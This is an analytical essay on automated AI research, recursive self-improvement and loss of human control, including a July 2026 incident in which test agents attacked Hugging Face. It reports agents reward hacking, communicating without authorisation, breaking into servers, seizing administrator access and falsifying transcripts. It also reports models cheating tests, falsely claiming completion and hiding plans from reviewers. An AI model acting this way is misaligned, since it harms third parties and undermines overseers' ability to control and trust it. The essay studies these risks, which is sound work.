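The hardest part of the loop to automate may be judging what to try next. Anthropic tested this with 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51 per cent of the time for the company's best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

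Cunningham and colleagues cite this as evidence that AI is getting better at research decisions, and the trend does support that. But the 64 per cent doesn't show that Claude usually has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the researchers had gone wrong. On another 127 moments where the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

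In a second experiment, which seems more impressive, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of computing power and 800 hours of combined agent time. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

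Anthropic calls this the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. Kirgis and colleagues list the same experiment among tasks that a program can score automatically. I. J. Good's machine that designs better machines would need to do more than tasks of this kind. The agents were trying to raise a score, and they could check it after every attempt. Much research has no such score, because the researcher first has to decide what evidence would settle the question.

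Kirgis and colleagues, mostly from universities and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether an AI agent could write a paper good enough for a top conference. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agent could not look up the answers. For each question, it got six days, $3,000 of model use, credits for computing chips and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's work.

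The agents did all the engineering without help. They understood the questions and proposed directions close to those the original authors had taken. They then tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. The original authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents fell short even though they sent their drafts through dozens of rounds of AI review. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human graders and never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and didn't fundamentally change course afterwards, even though they ended with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's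 own agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

Two papers are a very small sample, and graders who know an AI wrote a paper may be harsher or prefer their own approach. The study also didn't give a human team the same six days, so it can't show that people would have succeeded in that time. Still, a lack of time doesn't explain why the agents stopped early. The researchers plan to test newer models, and the result may soon be out of date.

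An alternative is to send AI-written papers to conferences without saying who wrote them, and a few have been accepted. Kirgis and colleagues give two reasons to discount these acceptances. A developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Also, when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, it found that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

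### Why one fast step is not enough

If AI speeds up only part of a process, the rest soon takes up most of the time. Suppose AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes 1−*f* for the part AI does not speed up, plus *f*/*s* for the part it does, so the whole job is done 1/((1−*f*)+*f*/*s*) times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

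If AI did 80 per cent of a job 10 times as fast as before, its part would take 8 per cent of the job's original time. The rest would still take 20 per cent, so the whole job would go about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI's part took no time at all, the job would go only 5 times as fast. However fast AI is, it has to take over at least half of the work to double the overall speed.

As a second illustration, if the 26 per cent of research that Claude leads were done 10 times as fast, research as a whole would go only about 1.3 times as fast. This is not an estimate of Anthropic's real gain, because a quarter of the work may not take a quarter of the time, and Claude also helps with most of the rest. If AI doubled the speed of the 90 per cent of work in which it at least collaborates, the whole would go 1.8 times as fast.

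Anthropic has already run into this limit. Human review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than the company's engineers can review it, and staff now have far more ideas and prototypes than the company can pursue. Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as fixing old faults. That work may be useful, but it doesn't bring the next model forward by as much time as a person would have needed to do it.

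### When would progress keep accelerating?

Amdahl's law describes a one-time speed-up. A laboratory that becomes 3.6 times as fast may then stay at that speed, and whether it keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues start from economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. In a simple version, the growth rate of AI capability, *A*, is proportional to R^λ·A^(−β), where *R* is the research input, all the effort that people and machines put into improving AI. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as AI advances.

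If AI systems do the research, so that *R* grows in proportion to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β) and rises only if λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β corresponds to *r*, the returns to research effort in the model by Chan and colleagues, and the threshold is again 1.

The table shows illustrative cases in which λ is 0.6 and capability initially doubles every 12 months. The last two columns give the doubling time implied by the growth rate at that later point.

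| Assumption | Growth rate proportional to | After one doubling | After five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, research input grows in proportion to *A* | A^0.1 | 11.2 months | 8.5 months |
| β = 0.8, research input grows in proportion to *A* | A^(−0.2) | 13.8 months | 24 months |
| β = 0.5, research input grows only with the square root of *A* | A^(−0.2) | 13.8 months | 24 months |
| β = 0.5, research input stops growing | A^(−0.5) | 17.0 months | 68 months |

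The first two rows differ only in how fast ideas run out, but progress accelerates in the first and slows down in the second. The acceleration is gentle at first. Taken literally, the first row's formula gives infinite capability after about 14 years, which is impossible, so some other limit would have to take over before then. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical case where capability reaches infinity in a finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power.

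They then test whether AI research already meets that condition by multiplying three quantities. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. The first quantity is the return to research, λ/β, which they put at roughly 1 because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the inputs to research have both been about tripling each year. The second is how much a more capable model raises research effort. The third is how strongly better algorithms raise capability, which they put at 6.5 using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Given their estimates for the first and third, the second would have to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for progress to accelerate by itself.

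Each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9 per cent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI. If researchers are now four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is roughly 4. At 15 per cent a point, they would be about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they add that human labour is only one input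 to research, so the true value may well be below 9 per cent.

This is useful evidence against the claim that a runaway loop has already begun, but the margin is smaller than it looks. One estimate listed in the paper is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. Replacing the tripling with that figure, and keeping everything else the same, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which a gain of 9 per cent would exceed. Faster growth in research input would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that the input is growing faster than the paper assumed.

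The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which the tools changed a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that the first 8 of the 16 points made researchers 1.3 times as productive and the last 8 raised the total to 4 times. Each of the last 8 points would then have raised productivity by about 15 per cent, right at the threshold. The authors think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

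Such an acceleration could be narrow or brief. AI helps most with work that is easy to check, and some of that work leaves little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, rewriting it can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of growth that stall when the parts AI can't improve become the bottleneck. They also think AI is more likely to accelerate first at tasks such as software and mathematics than at everything the wider economy needs.

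### How limited compute changes the result

The last two rows of the table show what a shortage of computing power could do. An AI researcher with a good idea still has to test it, and tests need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. If the supply of chips stays fixed while the AI researchers improve, research input grows more slowly than capability. In the third row, it grows with the square root of capability, which is enough to turn the accelerating case into one that slows down. In the fourth row, extra AI labour adds nothing once the chips are fully in use.

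Which row is closest to reality depends on how well clever researchers can make up for missing experiments, for example by running smaller ones or choosing them better. Nobody knows how well they can, and Cunningham and colleagues report only one attempt to estimate it, which was inconclusive.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are scarce even now. On 7 August 2026 the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable model at the time, because of early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week the chips allocated to training experiments on that class of models fell by 59 per cent, but work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed chips. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. OpenAI concluded that anyone who proposes to slow AI down should consider what the freed chips would be used for instead.

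Training compute can impose a separate limit, because some better algorithms only help in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, where *A* here is the efficiency of the algorithms and *T* is the training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, even a sudden flood of better algorithms discovered by AI would add nothing until the company had new hardware for a bigger run.

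More capable models bring in revenue and investment, which can ease these limits by paying for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this wider loop can produce an acceleration even if the research loop alone is too weak. The wider loop is slower, though, because it requires building data centres. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition got at least 20 data centre projects cancelled in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

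*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement as a loop that depends on how much a better AI helps research, how much harder further progress becomes, and how long an improvement takes to feed back into research. Some of the potential gain may be lost during development. If the gain is large but the delay is long, the loop could look like ordinary progress for some time.

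### Forecasts

Anthropic describes three possible futures: current trends stall, AI does most of the development while people set the directions, or AI systems build their successors themselves. It thinks the evidence points to the second for now. One trend it relies on is the growing length of the software tasks that models can complete. In METR's tests, models in March 2024 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person about 4 minutes. Two years later, models had the same success rate on tasks that take a person about 12 hours, and Anthropic says that in 2027 they could become able to complete tasks that take a person weeks.

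The failures Kirgis and colleagues found are a reason not to read that as a forecast of automated research. Completing a long task with a clear goal is different from noticing, partway through a long project, that the goal needs to change. Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from trying things, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that major new ideas arrive years apart. If so, AI could speed up research considerably without ever acquiring the judgement of a great scientist. That seems plausible, but it is a better argument for expecting faster research with people involved than for expecting research that runs without them.

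Published predictions differ partly because they concern different events. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60 per cent chance that some AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. They also cite a METR study from August 2025 that asked about "effective compute", which combines training compute with better algorithms. Experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that it would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8 per cent. Clark could be right even if that speed-up never comes, because a system could build its successor no faster than people would. The METR forecasts also predate most of the gains in coding agents described above.

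OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This target is weak evidence of when such a system will exist, but it shows what the company is trying to build. In the same week that OpenAI published its research figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

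*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence is not good enough to measure or predict the automation of AI research, and that it may be hard to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance. Almost all the data come from what companies choose to release. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has said it will let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its employees. These evaluators could check whether the 26 per cent figure is accurate, and whether the work Claude leads determines how soon the next model arrives.

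## Why might self-improvement weaken human control?

Self-improvement could weaken human control in four ways. New models might arrive faster than anyone can review them. A hidden flaw in one model might pass to the models it helps to build. The people who approve AI-run research might stop understanding it. Self-improvement might also work as intended and give the AI's owner more power than others can check. These four possibilities rest on different assumptions, and some have much better evidence than others.

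### Development outruns review

Suppose a company needs two months to test a new model properly. If it builds a model every six months, it can act on the results before the next one arrives. If AI systems take over the research and cut the interval to one month, two newer models will exist by the time the results come in.

This assumes that review can't speed up as much as development, and that the company won't wait for it. Both assumptions can be wrong, since software can do part of the reviewing, as Anthropic's monitors do, and a company can hold back a training run. But some tests take days or weeks whether people or software run them, such as tests of how an agent behaves over a long task.

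Review already appears to lag behind AI capabilities. In 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, ran two exercises about a loss of control at an AI company. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that the exercises showed monitoring and response were well behind what models could do. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* quotes the UN scientific panel on a similar "evidence dilemma", in which the evidence for a major decision may arrive too late to be useful.

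### Flaws pass to the next model

A model that helps build its successor can write the training code, select the training data and design the tests. It could pass on a flaw through any of these if the company's tests miss the flaw and the successor's training doesn't remove it.

A model that helps train its successor could pass on its own traits without intending to. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a language model with a particular trait, such as a fondness for owls, write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers acquired the trait, although nothing in them referred to owls. Misaligned behaviour spread the same way. The effect depended on both models having the same starting point, which limits the danger, but successive models from one company may well be related.

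*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) examines a plan for using AI agents in alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend. "Agent N" helps produce the evidence that "Agent N+1" is safe. If people accept that evidence, Agent N+1 starts work on the case for Agent N+2. Every later assessment relies on the ones before it. The plan requires that the original agent is not "scheming", or strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

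Small errors add up in such a chain. If each assessment had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a misaligned model, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. This illustration assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody notices one and goes back. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, and people correct them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't count on this, since a mistake might come to light only after a misaligned model is in use.

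### People approve research they no longer understand

An engineer with 300 changes to review lacks time, but the problem is harder when a reviewer has plenty of time and can't tell good work from bad. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks where this happens "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". These tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how far the results of a test on a small, safe model apply to a large one.

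Training can make mistakes in AI-run research harder to catch. If developers reward the AI for work that people approve, training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. The remaining mistakes may also be unlike those humans make. For instance, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Adding reviewers helps only if they don't all miss the same flaws. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain flaw one time in ten. If their misses are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If they are copies of the same model and miss it on the same occasions, all three still miss it one time in ten.

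Bowkis and colleagues also collect figures from the developers. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. The companies could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, whereas in open research nobody knows beforehand whether a task is possible.

Judging work is often easier than doing it, which weakens the argument above. A program can check a formal mathematical proof that no person can follow. People could therefore keep control of research that has a reliable check of this kind long after they stop understanding the details.

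### The leader gains power that others cannot check

This danger exists even if the AI is perfectly obedient. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and other staff, any of whom can refuse, but that a leader with a sufficiently capable AI workforce would need far fewer of them. This parallels Brynjolfsson's argument about workers' bargaining power.

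Self-improvement could turn one laboratory's small lead into a large one. If two laboratories' models double in capability every six months and one laboratory is three months ahead, its models are about 1.4 times as capable as the other's. If a self-improvement loop then halves the leader's doubling time while the follower's stays the same, the leader's models will be almost 6 times as capable after a year.

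For that to happen, the follower must be unable to copy, buy or steal what the leader has. The lead must also bring economic or military power, and the leader's own government must either fail to step in or be the one gaining the power. These are strong assumptions. Methods have spread quickly between AI companies so far, and a company that sells access to its best model also helps its rivals. But the starting positions are unequal. According to the panel's figures, reported by the Citizen, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. The panel adds that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

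Reducing one danger can increase another. Confining advanced research to a few trusted laboratories, for example, might make misaligned models less likely, but it would also give those laboratories more power.

### The UN panel's three conditions

On 21 September 2026 the UN's scientific panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which uses the definition of loss of control given earlier. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that all three conditions for loss of control had occurred together in a real system that summer: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

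According to extracts from the brief in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, greater competence usually improves a system that errs from ignorance, but it can make a system with a misaligned goal worse, because the system pursues that goal more effectively.

If a serious loss of control requires all three conditions, removing any one of them should prevent it. Developers can train the system for better goals, limit its capability or contain it. Self-improvement could undermine all three efforts at once. It raises capability by design, it might carry a misaligned goal from one model to the next, and it would take place inside the developer's own research systems, where an agent has the most opportunity to affect future models.

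### What happened at Hugging Face

The brief applies the conditions to an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. Each agent had to break into software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

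The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry for METR. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

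The agents were trying to get a passing score. They had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how the flags were obtained, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

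The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July. According to Scientific American, the damage Hugging Face disclosed was limited, and the company found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models.

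### How the three conditions fit

The misaligned goal was to cheat the test and hide the evidence. OpenAI found that similar cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had reinforced it. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' actions as an unintended byproduct of trying to solve the tests. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) instead blames people, calling the incident a foreseeable failure of governance because OpenAI chose the objective and conditions and deliberately left safeguards off.

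Branch is right about those choices, but they don't fully explain the behaviour. OpenAI had not asked for an attack on another company. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but went ahead anyway, while others refused to take part.

The agents' capability came partly from cooperation. They found previously unknown security flaws, divided up the work and built on each other's discoveries. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to collect information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues say the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

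OpenAI ran these tests without the protections it uses in its public products and without its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In a later experiment, using the standard ChatGPT instructions and software cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

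OpenAI also had an earlier warning. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant the May activity was. They repaired the affected system and restarted the tests. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the model responsible, which OpenAI used only internally.

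The outside inquiry was also limited. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at a single week and let the company redact non-public information. They were specialists whose only task was to work out what the agents had done, but they could not read all of the more than a thousand very long transcripts themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained passages that the agents had falsified, although always on a small scale.

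### None of this needed a self-improvement loop

The agents at Hugging Face were taking a test, not designing a successor or retraining themselves to become more capable. OpenAI traces the misalignment to reward hacking (getting a high score in an unintended way), persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and the adoption of other agents' goals. It doesn't list self-improvement as a cause. The other agent incidents disclosed in 2026 did not require a self-improvement loop either. 80,000 Hours, which considers loss of control the world's most pressing problem, reports in *'Warning shots' for AI* that they did no significant damage.

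A ban on self-improvement alone would therefore not have applied to the July tests. The incident still gives the argument for limits some indirect support, because a leading developer missed signs of misalignment for weeks in the kind of research system where a self-improvement loop would run. The agents also obtained administrator access to part of that system, though OpenAI does not mention any attempt to influence the training of another model in its account.

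For several days in July, nobody was effectively constraining the agents. This fits the panel's definition of loss of control, though the loss was not permanent because OpenAI eventually stopped them. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that future agents will stay controllable.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by an international group of experts, defined loss of control more narrowly, as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. According to the report, current systems lacked the capabilities for this, although they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Experts disagreed widely about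 how likely the scenarios were.

The events of July fit the finding about loopholes very well. They don't refute the judgement about capability, because people did regain control. Bengio chaired the report and co-chaired the panel, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

### The normal-technology objection

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and getting people and institutions to adopt those products. A breakthrough in methods can be sudden, but hospitals, banks and factories still have to test the products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. This tends to take longer for more dangerous uses.

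Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change the world. People can keep a very capable system under control by restricting what it has access to, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it. A company would not put a system in charge of something important until it had worked reliably where less was at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor think a deceptive system would probably reveal itself during that earlier use.

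Much of the Hugging Face incident supports them. The safeguards OpenAI left off were mostly ordinary and would apparently have made a great difference. The panel agrees that the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity. Kirgis and colleagues' failed research papers also suggest that fully automated research isn't imminent.

But the agents at Hugging Face took access that nobody had granted them. Slow adoption in the wider economy also does little to slow a self-improvement loop inside an AI company, which can adopt its own agents as soon as they work. Physical bottlenecks such as chips and long training runs do apply there. They may give people time to respond, but people have to use that time, and OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sightings and the attack.

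The two sides disagree about whether familiar safeguards will keep working as agents become more capable. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent similar incidents. The panel worries that agents could learn how the safeguards work and plan around them. The falsified transcripts are a small example, since a monitor depends on an accurate record. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation still accounts for most of what went wrong with the systems of 2026, but it is less convincing as a prediction about agents that are much better at hiding their actions.

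Some critics also question the motives behind the warnings. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and warned that people could lose the ability to understand and control AI. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, accused AI companies of asking for regulation to avoid liability for their own products. His accusation is a reason to look closely at the rules the companies propose, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real.

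### Could automated research make AI safer?

If AI can speed up the research that makes models more capable, it might also speed up the research that keeps them under control. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents this as a way for safety work to keep pace with growing capabilities.

The best evidence for this comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the results. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train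 on the test questions.

Each method's score on a test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, (score − baseline)/(optimum − baseline). The researchers combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that achieved 90 per cent of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third would score 0, although its ordinary average would be 60 per cent. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

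On all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for a trial on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, still worked. The researchers also asked 28 people with AI safety experience to propose methods for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on each. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human participants closed 20 per cent, according to Anthropic.

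That comparison favored the agents. The people had up to eight hours for each idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge this and read the result as a case for dividing the work, with people choosing the tests, agents finding promising methods and people refining those methods.

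A smaller experiment is closer to self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the fully trained Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This result is hopeful because an AI system made a stronger one behave better instead of passing on a flaw. But the audit covered only the ten chosen problems, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

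The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance, while a few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. They caution that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

The paper's earlier title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title is more accurate, because the agents could only work on failures that someone had already identified and learned to measure. A 30-minute training run and a fixed set of questions would be unlikely to reveal hundreds of agents working together for several days on an unauthorised project. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that such failures take longer to study, so safety could improve more slowly than capability, where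 feedback is easier to get.

They therefore agree with Bowkis and colleagues that the main difficulty is judging safety where no good test exists. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests approaching this problem by first having agents do a large amount of experimental work on the methods people use to evaluate AI, including methods for detecting scheming. The resulting methods would make it safer to hand over more of the research. This could work if errors in the early experiments are easy to find, but people would still have to decide when the methods were good enough.

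Amdahl's law applies to safety research too, so the judgements that people still have to make would limit how much automation could speed it up. The balance between safety and other research also depends on what companies fund. Safety work gets only a small share of Anthropic's research computing power, so even if agents were equally good at both, most of their effort would go into other research.

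## What would a limit on self-improvement forbid?

Proposals to limit self-improvement forbid different things. Some forbid an AI system from improving itself without a person's approval. Others require a developer to stop or wait when a system reaches a set level of ability or improves at a set speed. A prohibition on superintelligence forbids the end result but not the process of self-improvement. The same laboratory could break one of these rules and comply with the rest.

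Suppose AI agents run 90 per cent of a laboratory's experiments. The laboratory now produces a new model in six months instead of twelve, so its progress has doubled in speed. People still set the overall goals. A manager approves each large training run, but the agents' case for a run is hundreds of pages long and she can't judge whether it is right. Such a laboratory is plausible. In November 2026 METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

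### Approval by a person

Scientists from China and Western countries drafted the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* in Beijing in March 2024, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Under its first red line, an AI must not be "able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly give their "approval and assistance". The rule also applies to creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities", so it covers an agent that builds a successor as well as one that rewrites its own code.

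The word "able" makes the rule stricter than it looks. If the laboratory's agents hold the passwords for starting a training run, they are able to start one without the manager, so the laboratory breaks the rule even if the agents always wait for her. It complies if a run can't start without her own key. The word "assistance" adds little, because the rule doesn't specify how much help people must give, and people at this laboratory still set the goals and run a tenth of the experiments.

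The rule's main weakness is the word "approval". The manager approves every run explicitly and in writing, but the rule doesn't require her to understand what she approves. The rule would stop the laboratory only if approval meant an informed decision, as Article 36 argued about the soldier at the fire button. The agents could then propose only as much as a person could check, and progress would probably slow.

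The same wording also covers software that nobody worries about, such as a spam filter that improves itself without anyone's approval by retraining every night on new messages. A drafter could avoid this by applying the rule only to frontier AI. The scientists in Beijing wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. They also wanted developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines. This requirement might be a bigger problem for the laboratory than the approval rule, because the laboratory would have to show that its agents could not train a successor on their own.

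In September 2025, campaigners used the Global Call for AI Red Lines to urge governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "clear and verifiable" and strongly enforced. The Call's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists the organisers as the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), the think tank The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

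The call itself contains no red lines. The campaign's website, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, gives examples but says the campaign doesn't focus on endorsing any of them, since scientists and diplomats would have to work out the definitions. One example, quoted in *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance*, would prohibit deploying AI systems capable of "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

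This example differs from the Beijing rule in three ways that matter to the laboratory. The word "significantly" exempts the spam filter, though someone would have to define it. The example also drops the requirement that people assist. Finally, it forbids deployment, so if that means public release, it doesn't cover the laboratory's agents while they work only on the laboratory's own research.

At the end of November 2026 governments had no such agreement and were not going to meet the deadline. Two months earlier, CeSIA and The Future Society were still asking them to open negotiations. When the call was launched, Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* said it was unlikely to change much, largely because of American opposition. The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that President Trump told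 the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI developers' own safety policies include capability thresholds for AI research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks self-improvement because it could create "new challenges for human control". A model reaches the "High" level when it helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would. It reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research. This would be shown by either an agent that is better at research than human scientists or a new generation of model developed in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with this pace continuing for several months.

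OpenAI has to tighten security around a model that reaches the High threshold. It committed to halt development at the Critical threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be.

The invented laboratory would be well past the High level but far from Critical, since it is twice as fast as before, not five times, and its agents are not superhuman scientists. It would have to protect its models better against theft and could then continue. The manager's inability to review the runs doesn't affect whether the laboratory reaches either level.

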